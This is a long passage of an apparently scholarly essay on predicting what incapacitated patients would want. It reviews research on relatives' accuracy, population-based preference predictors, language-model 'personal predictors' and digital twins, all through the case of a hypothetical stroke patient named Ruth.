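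Later researchers did measure it, using a survey in which Americans rated their satisfaction with life, predicted their future rating and gave a new one about ten years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people had underestimated how much their satisfaction would change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, used the same survey to argue that most people had not underestimated it. On a scale from 0 to 10, their participants predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and the actual average was 0.97. Only 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much.

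So the illusion, at least for life satisfaction, is small and far from universal. Part of the gap may be random variation rather than illusion. People predict their future satisfaction and rate their present satisfaction in one sitting, then rate it again ten years later, so any random difference between the two days counts as change they failed to predict.

In the latest study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and compared the answers with data on nearly 167,000 people in four countries. The Americans ranked personality among the things that change least, but it changed about as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more. The study compared beliefs about others with population averages, so it doesn't show that individuals misjudge their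 own futures. None of this research measured treatment preferences either, though it gives some reason to be wary when a person writes that she will never change her mind.

### Which of Ruth's records should count for less

Ruth's email should count for less than it first appears to, because thirteen years have passed since she wrote it, and Lockhart and colleagues found that judgments became less stable over time. Inability to communicate, which Ruth wrote about, was among the states that older adults reconsidered most strikingly. For four of the five most severe states, between a quarter and a third of those who had first rated the state as worse than death later rated it as better. But most people did not reverse their judgment, and refusals tend to last, so the email is still weak evidence.

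Ruth's decision to accept treatment at 69 deserves more weight in judging how much she would endure, because it was recent and real. The acceptances that proved so unstable in the American study were answers about an imagined final illness. People who have just been ill tend, if anything, to want less treatment, so recent illness is unlikely to explain why she accepted it.

If Ruth told a nurse during a hospital stay that she'd had enough, her daughter should look for signs that she still felt that way once she was home. A message from a week when she was miserable should count for less, as should a form with refusal already filled in. If Ruth wrote at 69 that she had "always" felt a certain way about machines, that is good evidence of her view at the time but poor evidence of what she thought at 58. Anything she wrote before learning an important fact, such as how often people recover speech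 after a stroke, may still show what she valued even if her conclusion no longer follows.

A view that Ruth repeated should count for more than one she expressed once. A single email could reflect a bad day or an opinion she later dropped. If her daughter found the same view in a letter Ruth wrote at 64 and in a message from last year, both written when Ruth was well and in good spirits, it would be much harder to dismiss.

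## Predicting from relatives and from population data

Ruth's daughter can draw on a lifetime of knowing her mother, as well as on documents. Doctors turn to relatives largely because they expect this kind of knowledge to show what a patient would have chosen. Researchers have tested this expectation for decades and found that relatives predict patients' choices less accurately than most relatives think they will.

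### How often relatives are right

Researchers cannot directly test whether a relative's decision matches what the patient wants while incapacitated, because nobody can find out what the patient wants. Instead, they ask people who can still decide what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask a relative to predict the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

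Shalowitz and colleagues systematically reviewed 16 studies of this kind. In total, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios involved an intervention the patient would need to stay alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Some of that accuracy is luck, since random guesses would match about half of all yes-or-no answers.

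In these studies, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates did.

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies that included scenarios about dementia or other cognitive impairment, where surrogates' median accuracy was 71%. The evidence on whether discussion between patients and surrogates improves accuracy is mixed. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. But in a study of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure, and they were wrong just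 as often.

Perhaps people discuss treatments while picturing different illnesses. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description of the condition. All of those who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. With only 14 pairs, the experiment proves little, but a video is cheap to try.

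A newer Swiss study, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), compared what 667 people aged 50 or over thought their partners wanted with what the partners had said. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who gave exactly the right answer ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On resuscitation, 27% were wrong, and others said they had no idea. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make them look better informed than they were.

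The partners' best result, 81%, came from a question about forgoing all life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack, when doctors thought recovery of capacity unlikely. About 95% of the people in the sample wanted to forgo them, so someone who knew nothing about their partner and simply gave the usual answer would have been right more often than the partners were. Most of the shortfall came from the one in ten partners who said they had no idea, and knowing what most people want would have helped them.

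More confident people were somewhat more accurate. Out of three questions, people who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right than people who said they knew little. If Ruth's daughter says she is unsure, Ruth's doctors should take that seriously.

### Projection and distress

When relatives predict what a patient would want, they often choose what they would want for themselves. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, measured this at a hospital in Riyadh with 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would.

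The researchers compared the rankings using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. People's predictions of their relative's ranking correlated at 0.68 with their own ranking but at only 0.42 with the relative's. Adjusting for the predictor's own views lowered the second correlation to 0.26. The researchers concluded that 38% of the accuracy came from shared background, not from knowledge of the particular person.

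Projection can be useful when relatives have similar values. If a mother and daughter do, the daughter's own view is decent evidence of her mother's. But people project too much. Judging from the averages, the relatives' own rankings seem to have correlated at only about 0.35, so people assumed that their relatives were much more like them than they were.

The study also gives some reason to doubt the order in which the law usually ranks relatives. Spouses were the most confident, but siblings were the most accurate at predicting which treatment outcomes the other person would find unacceptable. Siblings were right 67% of the time, spouses 55%, and parents and children 35%, which is about what random guessing among the three possible answers would score. These results suggest that knowing someone all their life doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. However, the participants were mostly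 healthy and had an average age of 35, so the figures may not carry over to a 71-year-old and her daughter.

Relatives may be more likely to choose too much treatment than too little. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted.

Deciding can also distress relatives. Clayton and colleagues list strain, depression, anxiety and symptoms of trauma among the effects on unprepared surrogates, and Meier and colleagues note that distress is greater when surrogates don't know what the patient wanted. But the few studies available to Shalowitz and colleagues in 2007 did not show whether deciding was, on balance, a burden to families or helped them come to terms with what had happened.

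A predictor might therefore be useful even if it were no more accurate than Ruth's daughter. She might doubt herself less afterwards if its prediction matched hers, but more if it didn't.

### How a population predictor works

The population predictor, or P3, relies on what similar people say they want. Shalowitz and colleagues described the idea in 2007, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it into a formal proposal in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, Rid and Wendler's plan starts with large surveys. The method has four steps:

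1. Researchers ask a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and relevant experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations.
2. They use statistics to find out which characteristics go with which treatment preferences, and how strongly.
3. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters her condition and her characteristics.
4. The model returns the probability that she would want a given treatment.

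*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) gives a toy example in which an unconscious patient is a 34-year-old unmarried man with a college degree. If 90% of such men prefer one treatment, 8% prefer another and 2% don't mind, the model predicts with 90% confidence that he prefers the first. Real surveys rarely include enough people who match a patient in every respect, so a working model has to estimate the effect of each characteristic and combine the estimates.

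Doctors still have to decide how high the probability must be before they act on it. Sharadin thinks that any probability above 50% might be enough to choose between two treatments if they are equally good medically and nobody knows what the patient wanted. He adds that the threshold could reasonably depend on how ill the patient is, what the treatments might achieve and whether there is another way to decide.

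The model's builders also have to make choices that they cannot settle from the data. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions…?*, asks which characteristics a predictor may use and how much each should count, and points out that there may be several reasonable answers. One defensible model might include Ruth's religion while another left it out, and the two could predict different choices about her ventilator.

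### A simple rule that matched the relatives

An early test of the idea used a rule simple enough for a doctor to memorise. Shalowitz and colleagues looked for published surveys on what Americans in general wanted. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other surveys suggested that many people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them even a 1% chance of an acceptable life.

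From this, the researchers built a preliminary predictor. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it if the chance was lower. It did not use her age, sex, religion or anything else about her.

They then tried the rule on scenarios from the surrogate studies. They used only those that described a life-saving treatment and its likely result, and for which the original researchers had reported both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted treatment. Many scenarios gave no percentages and said only, for example, that recovery was "unlikely". For these, they had the rule predict refusal if the description was negative and acceptance if it was positive.

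The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both scores are higher than the 68% in the wider review, probably because the scenarios that qualified for the test were easier. Many were about the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as comas and resuscitation.

This result is striking because the surrogates knew much more about the patients than the rule took into account. But the rule gave the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, so its accuracy was the percentage of patients who had given that answer. If 80% of patients refused a treatment and the rule predicted refusal, it scored 80% and was wrong about every patient who wanted the treatment. The researchers hoped to do better by adding patient characteristics that would help identify the minority.

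If Ruth's mind is otherwise intact, the rule predicts that she would want treatment, because her 25% chance of speaking again is far above 1%. It would predict the same for anyone else with her prognosis, including people who had spent years telling their families they would not want treatment.

### The Swiss models

Researchers did not publish a machine-learning version until 2025. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which also supplied the couples in Meier's study. Their models predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

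They trained three models for different uses. A simple model used only demographic data, a clinical model used the sort of information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a personalised model used richer information about the individual's preferences, though this still came from survey answers. None of the models used people's letters or emails, unlike the language models in later proposals.

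The researchers measured accuracy with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test group. Each model was therefore tested only on people whose answers it had not been trained on. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points across the tests.

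All three models predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did. One of the models used only demographic data, so the advantage did not depend on medical records or richer personal information.

All the inputs together cannot have added very much either. Most people in the survey wanted CPR. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of 1,430 Swiss participants aged 58 and over wanted it, and the figure was 63.3% in Meier's sample of couples. A program that answered "yes" for everybody would therefore have been right roughly 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because these samples differ somewhat from the one that Starke and colleagues used, but it suggests that information about the person improved the best model's accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points.

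That is a real gain, but the models would still be wrong about roughly three people in ten. Partners in the survey could answer that they had no idea, while a model that always predicts "yes" or "no" never does, so the size of its lead over partners depends partly on how researchers score those answers.

The survey asked about CPR in the person's current state of health. Ruth's daughter is instead facing the question of whether to continue treatment after a stroke with an uncertain outcome. A model that predicts answers about CPR fairly well may be no help with that.

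Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no predictor had entered clinical practice in the 18 years since the original proposal. They blame researchers' approach rather than technical or ethical difficulties. In their view, researchers have tried to build a cleverer advance directive, which supplies a few general preferences regardless of the setting, and have paid too little attention to how doctors and families make decisions as a patient's condition changes. The focus on CPR fits this criticism, since a family in intensive care may have to reconsider treatment every few days as the prognosis becomes clearer.

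### Whether group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence

Even with an accurate predictor for decisions like Ruth's, her doctors would be treating her partly on the basis of what other people want. Marchegiani describes a common complaint that decisions about a patient should rest on her own values, not on broad correlations with her race, age or income. This complaint is one reason for the interest in the P4, which would use the patient's own words.

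Sharadin compares it with a puzzle about evidence in court. A blue bus hits a woman's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. In a civil case the woman only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, and her claim against the Blue Bus Company seems to meet that standard even allowing for the witness. Yet most American courts would not find the company liable on this evidence.

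Lawyers call this the problem of naked statistical evidence. Courts want some evidence about the particular bus. A second witness who said he saw a Blue Bus Company bus might be enough, even if he was so unreliable that his testimony should leave the court less certain than the 99% figure did. So the problem can't just be that the probability is too low.

In Sharadin's medical version, a patient's advance directive refuses extensive palliative care in exactly her present circumstances. The hospital provides it anyway, because people with her characteristics have a 99.94% chance of preferring it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor like this. People are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, so we can suppose the statistics are more reliable than what she wrote. The hospital is then more likely to give her what she wants by ignoring her directive, yet she still seems to have a complaint.

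She does, but I doubt it has much to do with statistics.

The hospital has overridden a decision the patient made while she was capable. That would be just as objectionable if the prediction came from a flawless study of her own letters. Ruth left no directive, so a prediction about her would not override anything she had decided.

Sharadin considers two explanations of the unease. One is that relying on statistics violates autonomy, because it treats people's preferences as products of their group membership when people may have formed those preferences for reasons. The other is that the unease is a mistake. Sharadin is more tempted by the second explanation, although he is often cited as a critic of predictors.

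Sharadin illustrates this with a dinner guest who has learned that people who listen to National Public Radio (NPR) tend to prefer wine to ale. The guest brings wine and tells the host, "I know you listen to NPR!" She might be insulted, because it sounds as if her taste in drink were just a side effect of her taste in radio. But if he explains that he wanted to bring something she would like and had only this to go on, she has little reason to resent it. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who thinks naked statistics are a serious problem in court should worry about them in hospitals too.

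The philosopher Stephen John raised a different concern in 2014, that a prediction might rest on facts the patient would not accept as reasons. One of his examples is Jane, an elderly, devout Catholic. She might regard her faith as a good reason to choose a treatment but think her age irrelevant. A predictor would use both if both correlated with people's choices. According to Sharadin, John does not claim that every use of a predictor has this fault.

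In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to these and other objections. They mainly argue that a predictor uses a patient's characteristics only as evidence of what she wanted. If people born in the Midwest were less likely to want aggressive treatment, a patient's birthplace would help doctors guess her preference. Her birthplace itself would not be a reason to withhold treatment, and the doctors would not have to believe that it had caused her preference or that she couldn't have chosen differently.

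They also argue that the bus case is a poor comparison. A court starts from the presumption that the company is not liable, and evidence has to overcome it. Many decisions about incapacitated patients have no such starting point. If a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, doctors may have no default in either direction, and it is hard to see why they should ignore relevant evidence. When a patient has no relatives and left no record of her wishes, statistics are at their most "naked", but doctors also have no better evidence to use.

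The distinction between evidence and reasons is a good answer to John, but it works less well for a patient who has said what evidence she wants people to use. The reply describes an unconscious woman, Tilquin, who was not proud of her birthplace and did not want it to influence decisions about her. The predictor has a 75% chance of identifying the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, but only a 55% chance if it doesn't. Jardas and colleagues say that using her birthplace would promote her autonomy but go against her wishes about how others decide for her. They accept that such wishes can be a reason not to use a predictor, but deny that the reason comes from autonomy.

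That seems too narrow a view of autonomy. If Tilquin gave the instruction while capable, she was exercising authority over her own care, much as she would have by appointing a friend to decide for her. Respecting that appointment would still be a way of respecting her autonomy, even if the friend was also a worse predictor than the alternatives.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the reply convincing but argues that it does not address an objection based on higher-order preferences (preferences about one's other preferences). He considers the objection a reason against using a predictor, though perhaps not a decisive one.

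### Whether a relative's guess is any different

If group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence, relatives should not be using them either. Suppose Ruth's daughter says her mother would want to continue, and a doctor asks why. She might answer that anybody would take a one-in-four chance, which is a claim about the population, probably based on a few dozen people she knows. She might say she would want it herself, which is generalising from a sample of one. Or she might describe how her mother coped with the treatment at 69, which is evidence about Ruth herself.

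Most relatives probably mix all of these without noticing. In the Riyadh study, people's predictions were closer to their own views than to those of the person whose wishes they were predicting. Sharadin briefly suggests that a surrogate's opinion might supply the individual evidence that statistics lack, but adds in a note that it might not, given how unreliable surrogates are. A daughter who is projecting her own views onto her parent doesn't supply that evidence.

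So the objection doesn't justify preferring relatives merely because their predictions sound more personal. Someone could still argue that Ruth's daughter should decide because she is family, or because Ruth would have wanted her to. Even if those are good reasons to give her the final say, they don't justify keeping the statistics from her.

A predictor makes the same mistake about everyone who is unusual in the same way, whereas relatives mostly make separate mistakes. For example, the rule from 2007 would be wrong about every patient who wanted to be kept alive in a permanent coma. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* raises this concern about patients whose preferences are atypical for their age or gender, and about those whom the training data represent poorly, for example because of migration or culture. A predictor could be more accurate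 than relatives on average and still be less accurate than families for patients from a religious minority. An average accuracy of 70.6% doesn't show whether this happens, so anyone testing a predictor should report its accuracy for different groups.

Relatives can also correct a prediction with things no survey asked about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people like Ruth would want treatment to continue, or odds of 4 to 1. Her daughter then considers the email. If people who would refuse are twice as likely as people who would accept to have written something like it, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If people who would accept are one and a half times as likely as people who would refuse to have gone through the treatment that Ruth accepted at 69, the odds then rise to 3 to 1, or 75%.

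The calculation treats the email and the treatment as independent pieces of evidence, which they may not be. It does show that Ruth's daughter can start with a group statistic and adjust it for what is particular to Ruth. It is hard to know how far to adjust it, because a survey can supply the 80% but none has measured how people who write emails like Ruth's go on to choose.

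## Building a model of one particular person

Proponents of the personal predictor, or P4, want to use what Ruth herself wrote and chose, which surveys leave out. They would adapt a language model to her records, describe her present condition to it and ask what she would have preferred. By early 2026 they had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. A team at the National University of Singapore is now developing a version that NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes as a "patient co-pilot". Other researchers have tested most of the predictor's parts, so there is a good deal of evidence about how well a model can imitate a particular person.

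### Gathering and dating the records

The original proposal by Earp and colleagues describes five versions of the P4, which differ mainly in their data. As Marchegiani lists them, a builder could use:

- the person's emails, social media posts and other everyday traces;
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments;
- her choices in experiments designed to bring out her values;
- information from the people who would decide for her;
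- surveys and health data from the wider population, as training for the underlying model.

Ruth has produced plenty of everyday writing, but very little of it will be about medicine. Whether anyone may use it without her permission is a separate question. Her answers to questions about treatment would be far more relevant, but she would have had to give them while she was well. Marchegiani objects that a person willing to do that could spend the time on an advance directive instead. Using information from relatives brings back their errors, including their habit of assuming that the patient wants what they themselves want.

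The builder also has to decide which years to include. To imitate Ruth as she was the day before her stroke, the builder might use only her last two or three years. That would keep her decision to accept treatment at 69 and drop the email she wrote at 58. Using everything would keep both, but whatever Ruth repeated most often might count most.

Marchegiani shows the danger with an invented patient, Alice, who is paralysed and brain-damaged after a car crash. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. More recently she told a close friend she had doubts, but she still told her family she agreed with the church because she feared their judgment. A model that learns from how often she stated each view will probably output the church's view.

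Earp and colleagues suggested training the model repeatedly on the most important sources. Marchegiani replies that anyone who already knows which records are important can simply read them. Besides, Alice spoke to her family and to her friend in private and during the same period, so a rule that favours private or recent material can't separate her remarks to them. Keeping the date and recipient attached to every record would help. Marchegiani says that training strips this context away, but a builder could write it into each training example. The model might still use it poorly.

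### Putting the records into a model

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers can fit one to a particular person in several ways.

The simplest method is prompting. The builder gives the model the person's records along with the question and tells it to answer as the person would. This preserves the records' dates and context, and anyone can check what the model received. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and Marchegiani expects that years of emails would exceed the limit.

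Retrieval gets round the limit by searching the records first and giving the model only the passages that seem relevant. The search may miss something important, such as a remark about a grandmother's last years that reveals a lot about Ruth's attitude to dependence but contains no medical words.

The original P4 proposal relied mainly on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the person's own material. This changes the model's internal numerical settings, so the builder doesn't have to fit everything into one prompt, but nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a particular email. Fine-tuned models also pick up style very readily, so a model trained on Ruth's letters will probably acquire her turns of phrase even if it learns nothing about how she would choose.

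Once the model has the records, someone has to describe the medical situation to the simulated Ruth, taking the same care over facts and wording as with any other question. The answer should come with reasons, preferably ones that cite a source her daughter can look up, such as a dated email. A fluent explanation without a source is much less useful. Even a good reason may have had no part in producing the answer.

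*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how clinical models respond to patients' stated preferences, uses a prompt that asks the model separately whether it acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values influenced its recommendation. The distinction is sensible because a model could mention how much Ruth loved conversation and then recommend what it would have recommended for anybody. The model's report of what influenced it could also be wrong.

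A builder can also gauge the model's confidence by asking the same question many times in different words and counting the answers. This is better than asking the model for a confidence level, because a reply of "80% sure" is only more generated text. The count measures only how consistent the model is, so its answers about Ruth could be consistent and still wrong.

### Tests on medical choices

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes the Swiss survey models as a preliminary "P4-like prototype", although those models didn't use anyone's letters or emails. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) tested ACPAgent, a system that does use a language model and recommends for or against CPR. Fifteen people aged 40 or over used it in four workshops. They picked the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and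 rated how they would weigh a longer life against pain and cost. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and recorded their own choice in each before seeing the agent's. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, with the person's preferences and latest responses in its prompt.

Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7%, which NUS Medicine cites as the agreement observed in an early prototype. But they gave their verdicts after reading the agent's reasoning, so this figure doesn't measure how well the agent predicted their choices. In nine of the 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind. The agent matched people's independent choices in 56 cases, or about 75%. A program that gave everyone the most common answer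 to each scenario would have matched 53.

The pattern of answers is more worrying than the total. From the second scenario onwards, the agent's recommendation matched the person's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. People changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and the agent anticipated only two of those changes. For the most part, it did no better than a rule that repeats the person's previous choice. Ruth's daughter could not use a model like that, because her mother's last known choice was about something else.

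Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* quotes Kenny Choo, whose team built the agent, warning against reading the 86.7% agreement as a measure of success. He says it could also come from acquiescence, too much trust in automation or "simply an agreeable model". He adds that when a system supplies the words, people may adopt a position that came from the model. This is a danger for any P4 that learns through conversation, because a relative might years later consult a record of the patient's values that the model had partly written.

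Researchers have tried other ways of bringing a patient's preferences into a model. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues explore language models as an aid to surrogates and clinicians, who may misunderstand the patient's values or project their own biases. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions by choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. In some experiments, GPT-4 had to predict 20 answers that the researchers held back.

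In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write that earlier work suggests models can predict average patient choices about 70% of the time when the patients in the data have similar preferences. A P4 needs to track the differences between patients, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the earlier work leaves open whether a model can do this.

### Digital twins

Outside medicine, researchers often call a model of a particular person a "digital twin", and they have tested twins of thousands of people. In the best-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They reported a normalised accuracy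 of 85%.

People often misread the 85% figure as the share of answers the model got right. The model gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, and when the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The 85% is the first figure divided by the second. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports the measure correctly, but then suggests that something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. Marchegiani, arguing on the other side, writes that the model inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time. The raw accuracy of about 69% is close to what relatives score on treatment questions, but the comparison is loose because the survey questions had nearly four possible answers on average and were not about medical treatment.

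In a recent revision that uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues give a more useful set of figures for the same survey:

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The personal information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of the person's own answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about an individual. It also needed surprisingly little information, since accuracy fell by only about two points when the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview.

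The model did much worse on five games in which participants played for real money. It predicted their choices no more closely than the group average did, however much information it had about them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how they act on those values when something is at stake. This is a reason to worry about using a person's letters to predict what they would decide about a ventilator.

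Other studies are less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans, built from their answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.72% accuracy, which was 87.67% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. But this first test did not compare the twins with models given less information about each person.

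*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins, models given each person's full records, in 19 new studies on subjects from politics to luxury goods. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only facts such as age, sex, religion and income scored 0.746, and models given nothing about the person scored 0.734. The full records helped more in telling people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.20, compared with 0.08 for models with no personal information. But 0.20 is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

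Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can look accurate while capturing so little about the person. Most answers to most questions are fairly close to the average, so a model scores well just by guessing the average. They therefore subtracted each question's average from the answers to it. In a data set where people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the remaining variation was stable, and most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people and coriander less, and neither preference follows from her general personality.

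The model recovered only about a tenth of these stable, question-specific differences, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was slightly more accurate than using the model.

On ten questions about policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences, but on 29 other questions it recovered less than 1%. The researchers don't know whether the records lacked the relevant information for those other questions or the model failed to use it. The model is probably at least partly responsible, since a simple statistical method that had also learned from other people's answers to the same question explained two to three times as much of the variation. It might therefore help to combine a P4 with the population surveys it was supposed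 to improve on.

Park and colleagues may have got better results partly because they used a newer model. Their survey data also covered attitudes close to the ones they tested, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. Ahn and colleagues similarly argue that a description of a person can reveal her particular view on a question only if it contains something related to that question. Choosing records close to the question seems to matter more than collecting many records.

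### Polished selves, wording and common opinion

Critics of the P4 doubt that people's writing shows what they really think. People tend to present the version of their lives they want others to see, especially on social media. This can also happen in private, as when Alice misled her own family.

*The Enduring Promise* offers several replies. Builders can use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. Some people express themselves more honestly online than face to face, and it might be possible to identify them because research suggests that they post more often and more personally. People also try to make a good impression when they plan their care with a doctor.

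The first reply is the best, although it gives up much of the appeal of using existing records. Even if we knew that Ruth was generally candid online, we wouldn't know whether she meant a particular remark about machines. The comparison with care planning is fair, but a person who fills in a directive knows that doctors may act on it, and so has a reason to be careful that Ruth didn't have when she was chatting with a friend.

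Sharadin also points out that politeness, word choice and other features of a prompt that shouldn't matter can substantially change a model's output. The P4's defenders reply that people are susceptible to framing too, and that builders can test prompts in advance, combine the answers to many wordings and let users choose only from prompts that work. *Twin-2K-500* gives them some support. It tested more than a dozen variations in format, prompting and model, and overall accuracy stayed within a similar range. But two prompts can be equally accurate on average and still give opposite answers about Ruth.

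Some apparent sensitivity in a model's answers is legitimate. One of ACPAgent's users said she would accept CPR if she assumed she would return to normal, but not if she expected to spend the rest of her life in intensive care with a tube. A model of her should therefore change its answer when somebody adds the tube to the scenario.

The evidence is strongest for the worry that models fall back on common opinion. Starke and Jox predicted that a P4 would do this. Its defenders replied that builders can adjust how strongly personal data affect the model, and that the size of the problem was speculative until tested. Some tests have now been done, and they mostly support Starke and Jox. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's personality scores from their writing, which is close to what a P4 would do with emails. In many of its tests, the predictions stayed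 near the population average or the model's default. The clearest exceptions involved only certain models and traits.

Ordinary training may be part of the cause. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work showing that the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into a helpful assistant, make it behave less like a human. In the same work, giving an off-the-shelf chat model a description of a person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

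Fine-tuning has not reliably solved this problem. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their original versions and found that the fine-tuned versions recovered less of what was particular to each person. One model's answers varied in a much more lifelike way after fine-tuning but matched the individual people less well. However, each model was trained on many people's survey answers. Nobody has yet shown what happens after fine-tuning a good model on one patient's letters, so the defenders' reply could still be right.

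Another ACPAgent user wanted CPR in most of the scenarios, although she thought it seldom worked. Her husband had died, and she did not want her children to feel guilty that nobody had tried. A model given her low opinion of CPR, and otherwise relying on what people usually want, would probably have predicted that she would refuse it.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

If a model does best with records close to the question, it does best with the records that a relative could most easily read for herself. This is the core of Marchegiani's dilemma, in which a P4 is unnecessary if the patient's records reveal her preference and unhelpful if they don't. Marchegiani holds that the tool's answer should match what the patient would have chosen and should rest on evidence of the patient's own values, not on patterns in the population.

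A lucky guess meets only the first standard. Marchegiani imagines a model that has picked up a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support after severe brain damage. The model might correctly predict a particular patient's choice, but her tastes in food and film were not her reasons for it. The P4 would then be making predictions in the same way as the population predictor, but less openly.

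The dilemma leaves out evidence between these extremes, and there seems to be a good deal of it. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school hasn't said whether she has a supervisor at work, but a full-time student probably doesn't have one. Much of what a P4 could contribute lies in such cases, where the records contain clues to the answer but don't state it.

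Marchegiani could answer that such an inference depends on general knowledge about students, which is a pattern in the population. That is true, but her own alternative depends on the same kind of knowledge. The search tool she prefers, which she calls a Patient Preference Retriever, would work roughly like this:

1. Software divides the patient's records into short passages and labels each with its date and source.
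2. It converts every passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. A doctor enters the decision, and a language model turns it into two statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its opposite.
4. The software finds the passages closest to each statement.
5. The family and doctors see the passages word for word, in two groups, with links to the originals.

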